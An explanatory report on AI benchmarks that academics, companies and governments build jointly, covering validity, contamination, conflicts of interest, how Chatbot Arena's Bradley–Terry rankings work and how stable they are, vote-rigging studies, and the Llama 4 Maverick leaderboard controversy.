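# AI benchmarks built jointly by academics, companies and governments: validity and governance

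## What a joint benchmark is and what can go wrong with one

An AI benchmark is a fixed procedure for testing and scoring AI models so that people can compare them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a dataset of test questions or tasks, combined with a metric that sums up a model's performance on them as a single number. The paper adds that a research community has to adopt the pair as its common way of comparing methods. For example, a file of a thousand arithmetic problems on one researcher's laptop becomes a benchmark only when other people start to report their scores on it.

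A model's provider is the company or group that develops it and submits it for testing. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how investors use such scores to decide which company to fund, and customers use them to decide which model to adopt. Moving up a few places on a leaderboard can therefore be worth money to a provider.

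In a joint benchmark, academics or nonprofits share the design, funding, data or operation with companies or government bodies. A prominent example is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by users' votes that began at UC Berkeley and is now the company Arena. Joint benchmarks existed by the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation, and IBM supplied data. Competitors trained their systems on a public dataset and submitted them to a referee for scoring. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could then check an experiment every hour.

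### Why the partners need each other

Companies own most of the models worth testing. Private businesses' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, puts industry's share of notable models in 2025 at over 90%. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. Outsiders need the provider's cooperation to test a model before its release or to learn what it was trained on.

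Companies also have the money to run benchmarks on the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching any given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, while the price of running the best available model rises by a factor of three to eighteen, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. Testing the newest models therefore keeps getting more expensive. *GardenBench* (2026) cites $40,000 for a single run of nine models on nine benchmarks, and $26,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Sums like these strain a small university group. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), providers reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power just to score well on ARC-AGI.

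Academic work lags behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of each test. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, many of the test dates are estimates, and the gap is only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state a date. The study did not establish the cause, but lack of access to models and slow publication are both possible.

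A provider cannot easily create trust in its own results. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a 2024 workshop Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Providers seem to recognise this problem too. At the same workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad listed a benchmark collaboration with Stanford among the company's forms of outside evaluation. Academics also bring methods and subject knowledge. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that people need years of practice in their field to write questions hard enough for the newest models, and that money alone cannot speed up their training. This is an economic argument, not a measurement, but it would explain why rich companies go to universities for test questions.

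Governments can legally order tests and compel disclosure, and the EU's AI Act already obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Governments can also give testers security clearance. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The tests will take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that providers also hand over versions with weaker safeguards. Few university researchers could get access to classified environments or to these versions. But under these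 agreements, the government's access depends on the providers' consent.

Each partner has something the others lack and can ask for something in return for sharing it. For example, a provider that lends an unreleased model may want a say in the report.

### Validity and reliability

To see what can go wrong with a joint benchmark, suppose a law faculty, an AI company and a national tax office build a test of tax advice with 500 questions, an answer key and a leaderboard.

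Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A construct is a quality that cannot be measured directly, as height can (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) notes that accuracy on textbook linear-algebra questions is directly observable, while "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, so going from one to the other needs an argument. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, treats construct validity as how well a task and a metric together represent the phenomenon of interest. Suppose the partners label their score a measure of tax advice, but all 500 tax questions ask for current rates and thresholds. A model could score 95% by recalling these and still advise a self-employed plumber badly, because good advice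 starts with noticing which facts the client has left out.

One way to test such a label is to compare scores across benchmarks. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores should correlate less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version, the latent factor model, treats each score as the shared ability multiplied by a weight, plus an error specific to that test. But a weak correlation does not settle whether the label is wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that without a precise account of the intended concept, one cannot tell whether the measurement failed or people disagree about the concept. Joint benchmarks seem especially prone to this problem. The tax office may take "good advice" to mean advice that keeps people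 within the law, while the provider takes it to mean advice that customers like.

How much a loose label matters depends on how the benchmark is used. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can support a claim about a general ability such as "language understanding". But a benchmark with a doubtful label may still rank models usefully. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of this on ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images, made as unlike ImageNet as they could, and retrained the main models of the period on it. The models ranked in the same order, although accuracy figures generally do not carry over between datasets. Rankings are less stable on benchmarks that combine many language tasks, where adding a few weak models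 can change the order at the top.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If the same model scores 81% on the tax test on Monday and 74% on Tuesday, with nothing changed, the test is unreliable. Language models' answers vary from run to run, even with the randomness setting at zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore advises testers to put each question to the model several times and report the uncertainty. Scores also vary when human graders give the same answer different marks.

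How testers access a model also affects benchmark results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports repeat tests of several commercial models. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, GPT 5.3 Instant had a test–retest reliability of 99.1% through the API, the connection that programmers use, and 90.9% through the chatbot interface. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking had a reliability of 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the chatbot interface.

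A test can be perfectly reliable and still rank models wrongly. Suppose the tax office wrote the answer key, and 60 of its 500 answers are wrong because they rest on last year's law. A model that knows the current law perfectly scores 88%, while a model that memorised last year's law scores 100% and takes first place. Repeating the test would produce the same scores and only make everyone more confident in the wrong ranking.

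### Contamination and holdout sets

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. If the law faculty posts its questions and answer key online and a provider's software collects the page while gathering training data from the web, the next model may answer from memory. Contamination can be accidental, as in this example, or deliberate. Wohnig and colleagues call it increasingly inevitable with training sets of trillions of words, and cite an audit in which GPT-4 filled in masked MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

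The Max Planck Institute's article compares a contaminated model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. Its remedy is to give all the models the same practice material before testing and comparing them. The tester therefore needs permission to train the models further, as well as to send them questions.

The more common defence is a holdout set, meaning test items or answers kept from a party so that someone else can check its results. Suppose the law faculty withholds 100 of its 500 questions, chosen at random. If the provider's model scores 93% on the 400 it could have seen and 70% on the other 100, the faculty has good reason to suspect that the higher score is partly due to memorisation. NIST offers a government version of this through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, which runs volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. NIST presents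 itself as a neutral third party in the programme.

If a holdout set is hidden from the public but not from the provider, it guards against accidental collection of the questions from the web but does nothing to check the provider. Repeated use also weakens a holdout set, because contestants who see a new score after every attempt gradually learn about the hidden questions. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), who studied more than a hundred competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle, describe how these competitions allow for this. Contestants test repeatedly against one set, which is used for a public ranking, and the final ranking uses a separate set only once.

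Keeping a test private has drawbacks. Wohnig and colleagues object that the keeper alone controls access, updates and scoring. Outsiders also cannot inspect the questions, so nobody outside the tax office would have found the 60 outdated answers if that test had been private. Hiding the questions also does not ensure that they are the right ones. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six providers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most of the benchmarks and further from it on a few, depending on which skills earned credit on the hidden test. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it does not show how often this happens in practice.

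### Selective disclosure and conflicts of interest

Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others after seeing them. It can mislead even when every published number is accurate. Suppose the provider runs five versions of its model on the tax test. Each has a true score of 80, but chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 82.3. If the provider publishes only that score, it gains more than two points by luck, and readers who do not know about the other four cannot correct for it.

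Dave and colleagues treat a form of selective reporting by providers as normal. In their simulation, a model's published score is its highest so far, so it can rise but never fall. Governments can also be selective. A tax office, for example, could hold back the whole report because it dislikes an embarrassing result. One safeguard is preregistration, in which the testers write down and approve their experiments before they have any results. Under the International Network's guidance, they also draft the report before they start work on the model.

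Someone has a conflict of interest when they are responsible for a fair result but stand to gain from a particular one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this concern about private evaluation companies with financial ties to model developers, and suggests that they publicly disclose those ties. In the invented case, suppose the professor who grades the tax answers gets half of her research budget from the provider. She has a conflict of interest from the day she and the provider agree on the funding, even if she later grades every answer honestly.

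Bias is a distortion in the result itself, and proving it takes separate evidence. The faculty could ask a second grader, who does not know which model wrote which answer, to mark everything again. If the sponsor's model drops several points while the other models' scores stay the same, that is evidence of bias. If the two sets of marks agree, the conflict of interest still exists, but the accusation of biased grading is much weaker. Bias can also arise without any conflict, as when a grader with nothing to gain prefers long answers.

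Researchers don't yet know how often conflicts of interest bias AI testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to detect and contain. It calls for research into when and how evaluators are swayed. For now, readers who learn that a provider paid for a benchmark should have reason to examine the scores more closely, but they can't justify lowering them by a set amount.

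### Four questions to ask

For any joint benchmark, a reader can look harder by asking four questions:

- What is measured? The answer should come from the questions and the scoring rule, since the benchmark's name may promise more.
- Who pays? The questions, the computing time and the staff are separate bills, and different partners may pick them up.
- Who sees the data? This covers the test questions, the answers and the models' responses, and it matters whether a provider sees them before or after testing.
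- Who decides on publication? A provider's right to withdraw a bad score counts here, and so does a government's right to keep a report secret.

The answers have to be read together. If the provider pays for the whole tax benchmark but never sees the questions, and the law faculty must publish every score under its contract, the funding gives the provider little influence over the result. A provider has considerably more influence if it can veto publication, even if it pays nothing.

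## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking, and how stable the ranking is

Chatbot Arena began in spring 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces the group to a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. The first leaderboard ranked nine models on one week of votes (launch post, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*). The project's main paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports that by January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. In 2025 the project, by then called LMArena, counted over three million votes and more than 400 models.

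Fixed question sets are vulnerable to contamination and need an answer key, which many everyday requests, such as "help me word a difficult email to my landlord", don't have. Chiang and colleagues wanted to avoid both problems, so Arena takes its questions from whoever visits the site and lets the same visitors judge the answers.

### One battle

A user types any prompt, and two models chosen by the platform answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The user can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if cast while the models were anonymous, and the platform draws a new pair after every vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention the name of a model or its company, since this could reveal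 which model is answering.

Users choose which of two answers they prefer instead of scoring each one, because thousands of strangers would not share a marking scheme. Two users can each state a preference even if one might give an answer seven out of ten and the other might give it nine.

### From votes to scores

Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess rating system. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was a surprise. Recent games count most, which suits chess players because their form changes. But a fixed version of an AI model does not improve between votes, so the order of the votes should not matter. Arena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues say the switch was made to get better statistical estimates.

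The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one strength number and derives win probabilities from the differences. On Arena's scale, if model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025, and 10 to that power is 0.944. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.944 gives 0.514, so A should win 51.4% of its battles with B. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

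Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. A score of 1,400 is therefore not "40% better" than a score of 1,000. To keep the whole scale from drifting, Arena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

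A computer searches for the scores that make the users' votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, the best-fitting lead is 100 points. With more models, the scores have to fit all the pairs together. Suppose B also beats C in 64% of their battles. Then B leads C by 100 points, A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if those two have never met. A new model can therefore be ranked without facing every other model, and a vote can move the scores of models that took no part in the battle.

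Careless votes tend to shrink the gaps between models. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Arena's users agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the users' votes against Llama-2-13B, but 89.4% of one student's. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of about 254 and 370 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such mistakes don't reverse the ranking if they affect all models equally, but they make close models harder to tell apart.

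### How many votes a lead needs

Suppose model A's true lead over model B is 10 points, so that users prefer A in 51.4% of direct battles. After n votes, the 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions) extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed share. If the observed share is also 51.4%, the interval after 1,000 votes runs from 48.3% to 54.5%, which includes an even split. It excludes 50% only once 0.98/√n falls below 0.0144, which takes about 4,600 votes.

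Even 4,600 votes would settle the matter only about half the time, because chance puts the observed share below 51.4% as often as above it. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard, a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and one half, the required number of votes is about 2.63/δ². A model that wins 56% of its battles has a δ of 0.06 and needs about 731 votes. Because δ is squared, halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes:

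| Lead in points | Chance of winning | Direct votes for a 95% interval to exclude a tie | Direct votes for a 90% chance of detecting the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 3,180 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 | 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 134 |

These are direct votes between the two models. Votes against a common opponent also help, but each gives less information. If A and B are each compared only with C, a model of similar strength, it takes about four times as many votes in total to measure the gap between A and B as precisely. For a 10-point lead, that is about 18,500 votes instead of 4,600 direct votes.

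Lee also examined how often real comparisons are this close. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, most were easy to tell apart. The median win rate for the stronger model was 82% (δ = 0.32), and 26 votes would be enough to detect a difference that large. But in six pairs the win rate was within ten percentage points of even, and a typical one needed about 500 votes. Leaderboard users usually want to know about such pairs, since neighbours in a ranking have similar strength. These figures are a best case, because Lee discarded ties. Lee's main conclusion is that failing to find a difference often reflects too few votes and is no reason to call two models equal.

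Lee proves that choosing prompts more cleverly cannot save many votes when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, as it usually is on Arena. MT-Bench can do better because it uses 80 fixed questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee also argues that leads are generally larger on MT-Bench, but the paper's figures support this only weakly. The median margin on MT-Bench was 0.285, slightly below Arena's, and three of the 15 pairs were close. The variance comparison is better evidence because it holds the models constant. MT-Bench gets steadier results by giving up the open-ended prompts that Arena was built to collect.

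### Ties, intervals and ranks

The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts every decisive vote as two wins for the winner and every tie as one win for each model. Suppose A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20. A then has 120 wins out of 200, or 60%, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. Dropping the ties would leave A with 50 wins out of 80 and a lead of about 89 points. Counting ties therefore brings the two models' scores closer together, which seems reasonable, since users' frequent inability to choose between two models is some evidence that the models are alike.

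Arena publishes a 95% interval with each score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that released the ranking code, includes a short program that computes scores and intervals from a public set of votes, so outsiders can try the method. When two models are very close, the intervals are more informative than the order. If one model led another by a single point, the arithmetic above implies that an interval around its share of wins would exclude a tie only after about 460,000 direct votes.

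Two common ways to compute such intervals are the bootstrap and the sandwich estimator. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the votes, refits the scores each time and records how much they move. The sandwich estimator is a formula based on the actual scatter of the votes around the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower in large samples. It also remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation, although the interval then describes the best-fitting score, and individual win probabilities can still be wrong. In simulations with artificial models of known strength, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should.

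The leaderboard's ranks take the intervals into account. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "raw rank", which is simply a model's place in the order of scores, together with a "rank spread". The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Take four invented models:

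| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,470 | 1,465–1,475 | 1 | 1–1 |
| X | 1,458 | 1,453–1,463 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Y | 1,450 | 1,444–1,456 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Z | 1,440 | 1,432–1,448 | 4 | 3–4 |

Model Y is in third place, but it could be second, because its interval overlaps with model X's, or fourth, because it overlaps with model Z's. Arena treats models with overlapping intervals as tied. News reports and company announcements that give only the raw rank omit this uncertainty.

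The confidence intervals account only for random sampling error in the votes. If visitors to the site have different tastes from the people who will use a model, more votes will narrow the interval but leave the score just as unrepresentative.

### Which models meet, and how reweighting corrects for it

The 2024 paper describes a rule for choosing which pairs of models to show voters more often. It favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, which tend to be those with few votes or erratic results. In a simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The saving was much smaller for the scores themselves, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

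The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is looser. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The rest can include unreleased versions that providers test under anonymous labels. An earlier version from April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed more battles for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If those votes come from battles against opponents of similar and well-known strength, the interval around the model's score is about 22 points either way.

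The ranking code weights each vote to correct for unequal selection of model pairs. In the 2024 method, the weight is one divided by the probability that the platform would pick that pair. If one pair makes up 4% of battles and another 1%, a vote on the rarer pair counts four times as much, so both pairs have the same overall influence on the scores.

According to Arena's policy, this reweighting means the scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities are. This is right in a limited sense. The proof by Chiang and colleagues requires every pair to have some chance of selection, and no weight can recover battles that never take place. Arena never compares a retired model with models that arrive later. Heavy weights also make the scores noisier, since a few votes on a rare pair then influence them as much as many votes on a common one. And the reweighting corrects for how Arena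 selects models but not for which prompts visitors choose.

### Four assumptions behind a single score

The Bradley–Terry scores summarise the votes well only if several assumptions roughly hold. One is that sampling is unbiased, meaning that the battles resemble the comparisons the scores are supposed to describe. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records in Polish can learn only a little from such votes.

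To rank all the models together, Arena also needs votes that connect them, directly or through other models. Suppose five Chinese models are compared only with one another, and so are five American models. The votes can rank the models within each group, but adding 200 points to every Chinese model's score would fit the votes equally well, so the data cannot show which group is better. A few votes between the groups would fix this in principle, but the comparison between the groups would then rest on those few votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Arena's retirement of models makes its rankings less reliable, partly because it leaves fewer comparisons connecting the models.

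Arena's ranking method also assumes that a model's strength is the same for every task. Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 against Llama-2-70B on samples of 30 prompts from different topics, with another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points on Arena's scale. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A single score averages over such differences, so GPT-4's lead would grow if more programmers visited the site, even if neither model changed. Arena also publishes separate rankings by category and a version that adjusts for the style of the answers, but each ranking still gives a model a single score.

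The last assumption is transitivity: if users generally prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. A group can violate this even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of Arena's voters are programmers, who rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third are novelists, who rank them B, C, A, and a third are translators, who rank them C, A, B. Programmers and translators prefer A to B, so A beats B in two-thirds of their battles. Similarly, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time.

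No three scores can reproduce this cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. If all pairs meet equally often, the best fit gives the three models the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for each model in every battle, which is wrong by 17 percentage points. More votes narrow the confidence intervals around these equal scores but don't correct the error.

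Unequal sampling makes the result worse. Suppose that A and B meet in 900 battles, while B and C meet in 90, as do C and A. Without reweighting, the best fit puts A first, 51 points ahead of C and 102 ahead of B. It predicts that A will beat C 57% of the time, but A wins only 33%. If B and C had met most often, B would have come first. Reweighting makes all three scores equal again, but the predictions are still wrong. Full cycles are probably uncommon among models with distant ranks, because their overall quality differs enough to prevent them. They are more plausible near the top, where models are close and have different specialities. A reader comparing two particular models should look at their direct battles as well as their scores.

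### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete from a data set to change its top model. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated the influence of each vote, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ranking exactly. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same company's model. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

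In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets carry the most weight in a Bradley–Terry fit, because a vote shifts a model's score roughly in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. A careless vote can therefore do more damage when a strong model meets a weak one than when the two are closely matched.

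The count of two votes mainly shows that the top two models were almost level. Close competitors are easy to swap in any ranking. In a data set of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team, and few people would conclude that basketball results are meaningless. MT-Bench was much steadier, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also compared only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

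Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this work to other kinds of change. On the same Arena data, they could replace the top model by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Huang and colleagues had needed only two deletions. For WebDev Arena, a related ranking of models that build websites, the two studies' counts differ by a factor of ten (179 deletions and 18). Both methods are approximate and can miss the smallest set of changes that would replace the top model, so their counts are upper limits on the true minimum.

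They then set a harder test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in some data sets changing 5% of votes or fewer was still enough. A reader who considers the intervals is therefore much better protected than one who reads only the ranks, but not completely. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which deleting a few votes meant that a model was no longer the sole leader, even in a ranking that already took intervals into account.

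Random errors in the votes affect the ranking much less than errors chosen to change it. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues picked the changes at random, the overall order hardly moved, but they tried at most 30 changes among 57,477 votes. In a stronger test by Zhao and colleagues, a case study that Huang and colleagues report, replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two of the models by up to five places. This required thousands of times more bad votes than the worst-case deletions.

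Removing a whole model can also reorder the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model and all its battles could shift ranks across the leaderboard. This would not happen if the four assumptions held exactly and votes were unlimited, because the gap between any two models would be the same with or without a third. In practice, an operator's decision to retire a model can change the ranks of unrelated competitors. The vote counts in both studies come from an early Arena data set with 64 models and may not carry over to the present leaderboard, which has many more votes.

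### Whether the voters change

Arena combines votes from different months, so its ranking could also become unstable if users' standards changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that a provider had promised not to change.

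The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% across the whole sample. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The topic, difficulty and language of the prompts did not explain the change. New voters did not explain it either, because the same voters (identified by their network addresses) also became harsher. Voters most likely became harsher because they had got used to better models.

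In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This stability supports Arena's original decision to ask voters for comparisons. If Arena had asked for marks out of ten, a model released in 2023 would have appeared to get worse every month.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average one from May 2023, a gap of about 220 points. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same, 19.4% at the beginning and 20.6% at the end. Arena scores thus rose while users' satisfaction barely changed. The distinction has become more important since July 2026, when Arena introduced AutoEvals, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals rank models using reward models, AI systems that predict people's preferences, based on millions of past votes. Past comparisons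 seem fairly safe to reuse this way, at least over the period of the study, but old "both are bad" votes reflect a standard that has since changed.

### Deliberate manipulation

A high rank is valuable, so someone might vote dishonestly to obtain it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes. About 27,000 new rigged votes raised one low-ranked model 15 places, compared with one place for the same number of honest votes. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and more realistic conditions, two methods of manipulation gained an average of five and three places.

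The defences tested against vote manipulation helped only partly. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the crudest manipulation method. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results also reduced the gains, but the most effective methods still moved a model up by at least six places. Statistical tests for unusual voters caught some forms of manipulation and missed others. Arena's own early detector also missed some abnormal users. In a trial by Chiang and colleagues with 25 abnormal and 25 ordinary users, one setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

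Another approach is to make dishonest voting expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, recommends requiring users to log in, so that a manipulator needs many accounts. Limiting the votes per account increases the number of accounts needed, and CAPTCHA tests add a small cost to every vote. At the time, Arena already had bot protection, vote limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and a CAPTCHA. It knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

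Some of these measures also affect honest users. People who have to log in may behave differently or stay away, which changes the sample of voters. The researchers also tested a defence in which Arena would publish slightly altered scores, to help detect manipulators who followed the public ranking when voting so that they looked like normal voters. Larger alterations made manipulators easier to detect, but also put more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

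## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: what a preference vote measures

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version second on the leaderboard. But people could download only the ordinary version, so the sentence combined the ordinary version's cost with the experimental version's score.

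By 7 April several testers had found that Maverick did much better on Arena than on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that services hosting the new model needed several days to set it up correctly, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. Set-up problems may well explain some of the uneven quality in the first week, but they don't explain why a different version was on the leaderboard.

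Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect". It added that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. Arena also had users vote on the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

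The fall from second to 32nd place may exaggerate the difference in quality, since The Decoder cautioned that the models' scores were often only marginally apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, the released version ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*). The two lists cover different models, so 15th place on one does not contradict 32nd on the other, but neither result supports ranking the released version second.

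### Arena's rules before and after

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. The policy LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, access through an API or use as a public service. But Arena had not specifically forbidden providers to test customised versions, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions, and Cohere, another AI company, counted as many as 27 private variants from Meta on Arena in a single month.

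LMArena promised to update its policies. By 27 May 2025, if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release, it was marking scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In September it introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that a provider had tested anonymously before release (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The tag stays until the model has enough post-release votes. A provider that tunes a special version for the test should therefore eventually lose the benefit, though it could still advertise the early score on launch day.

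A rule in Arena's April 2026 policy is closer to the Llama 4 case. A provider that previews a model openly on Arena and wants a score before the full release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule relies largely on the provider's word. The April policy also let providers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, which can change the length and tone of every answer. Arena's later policy omits that option.

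### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry equation

Better rules can ensure that the leaderboard lists the right version, but we would still need to know why voters strongly preferred the experimental one. The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. If voters rewarded those features, the score may have low construct validity as a measure of knowledge or reasoning.

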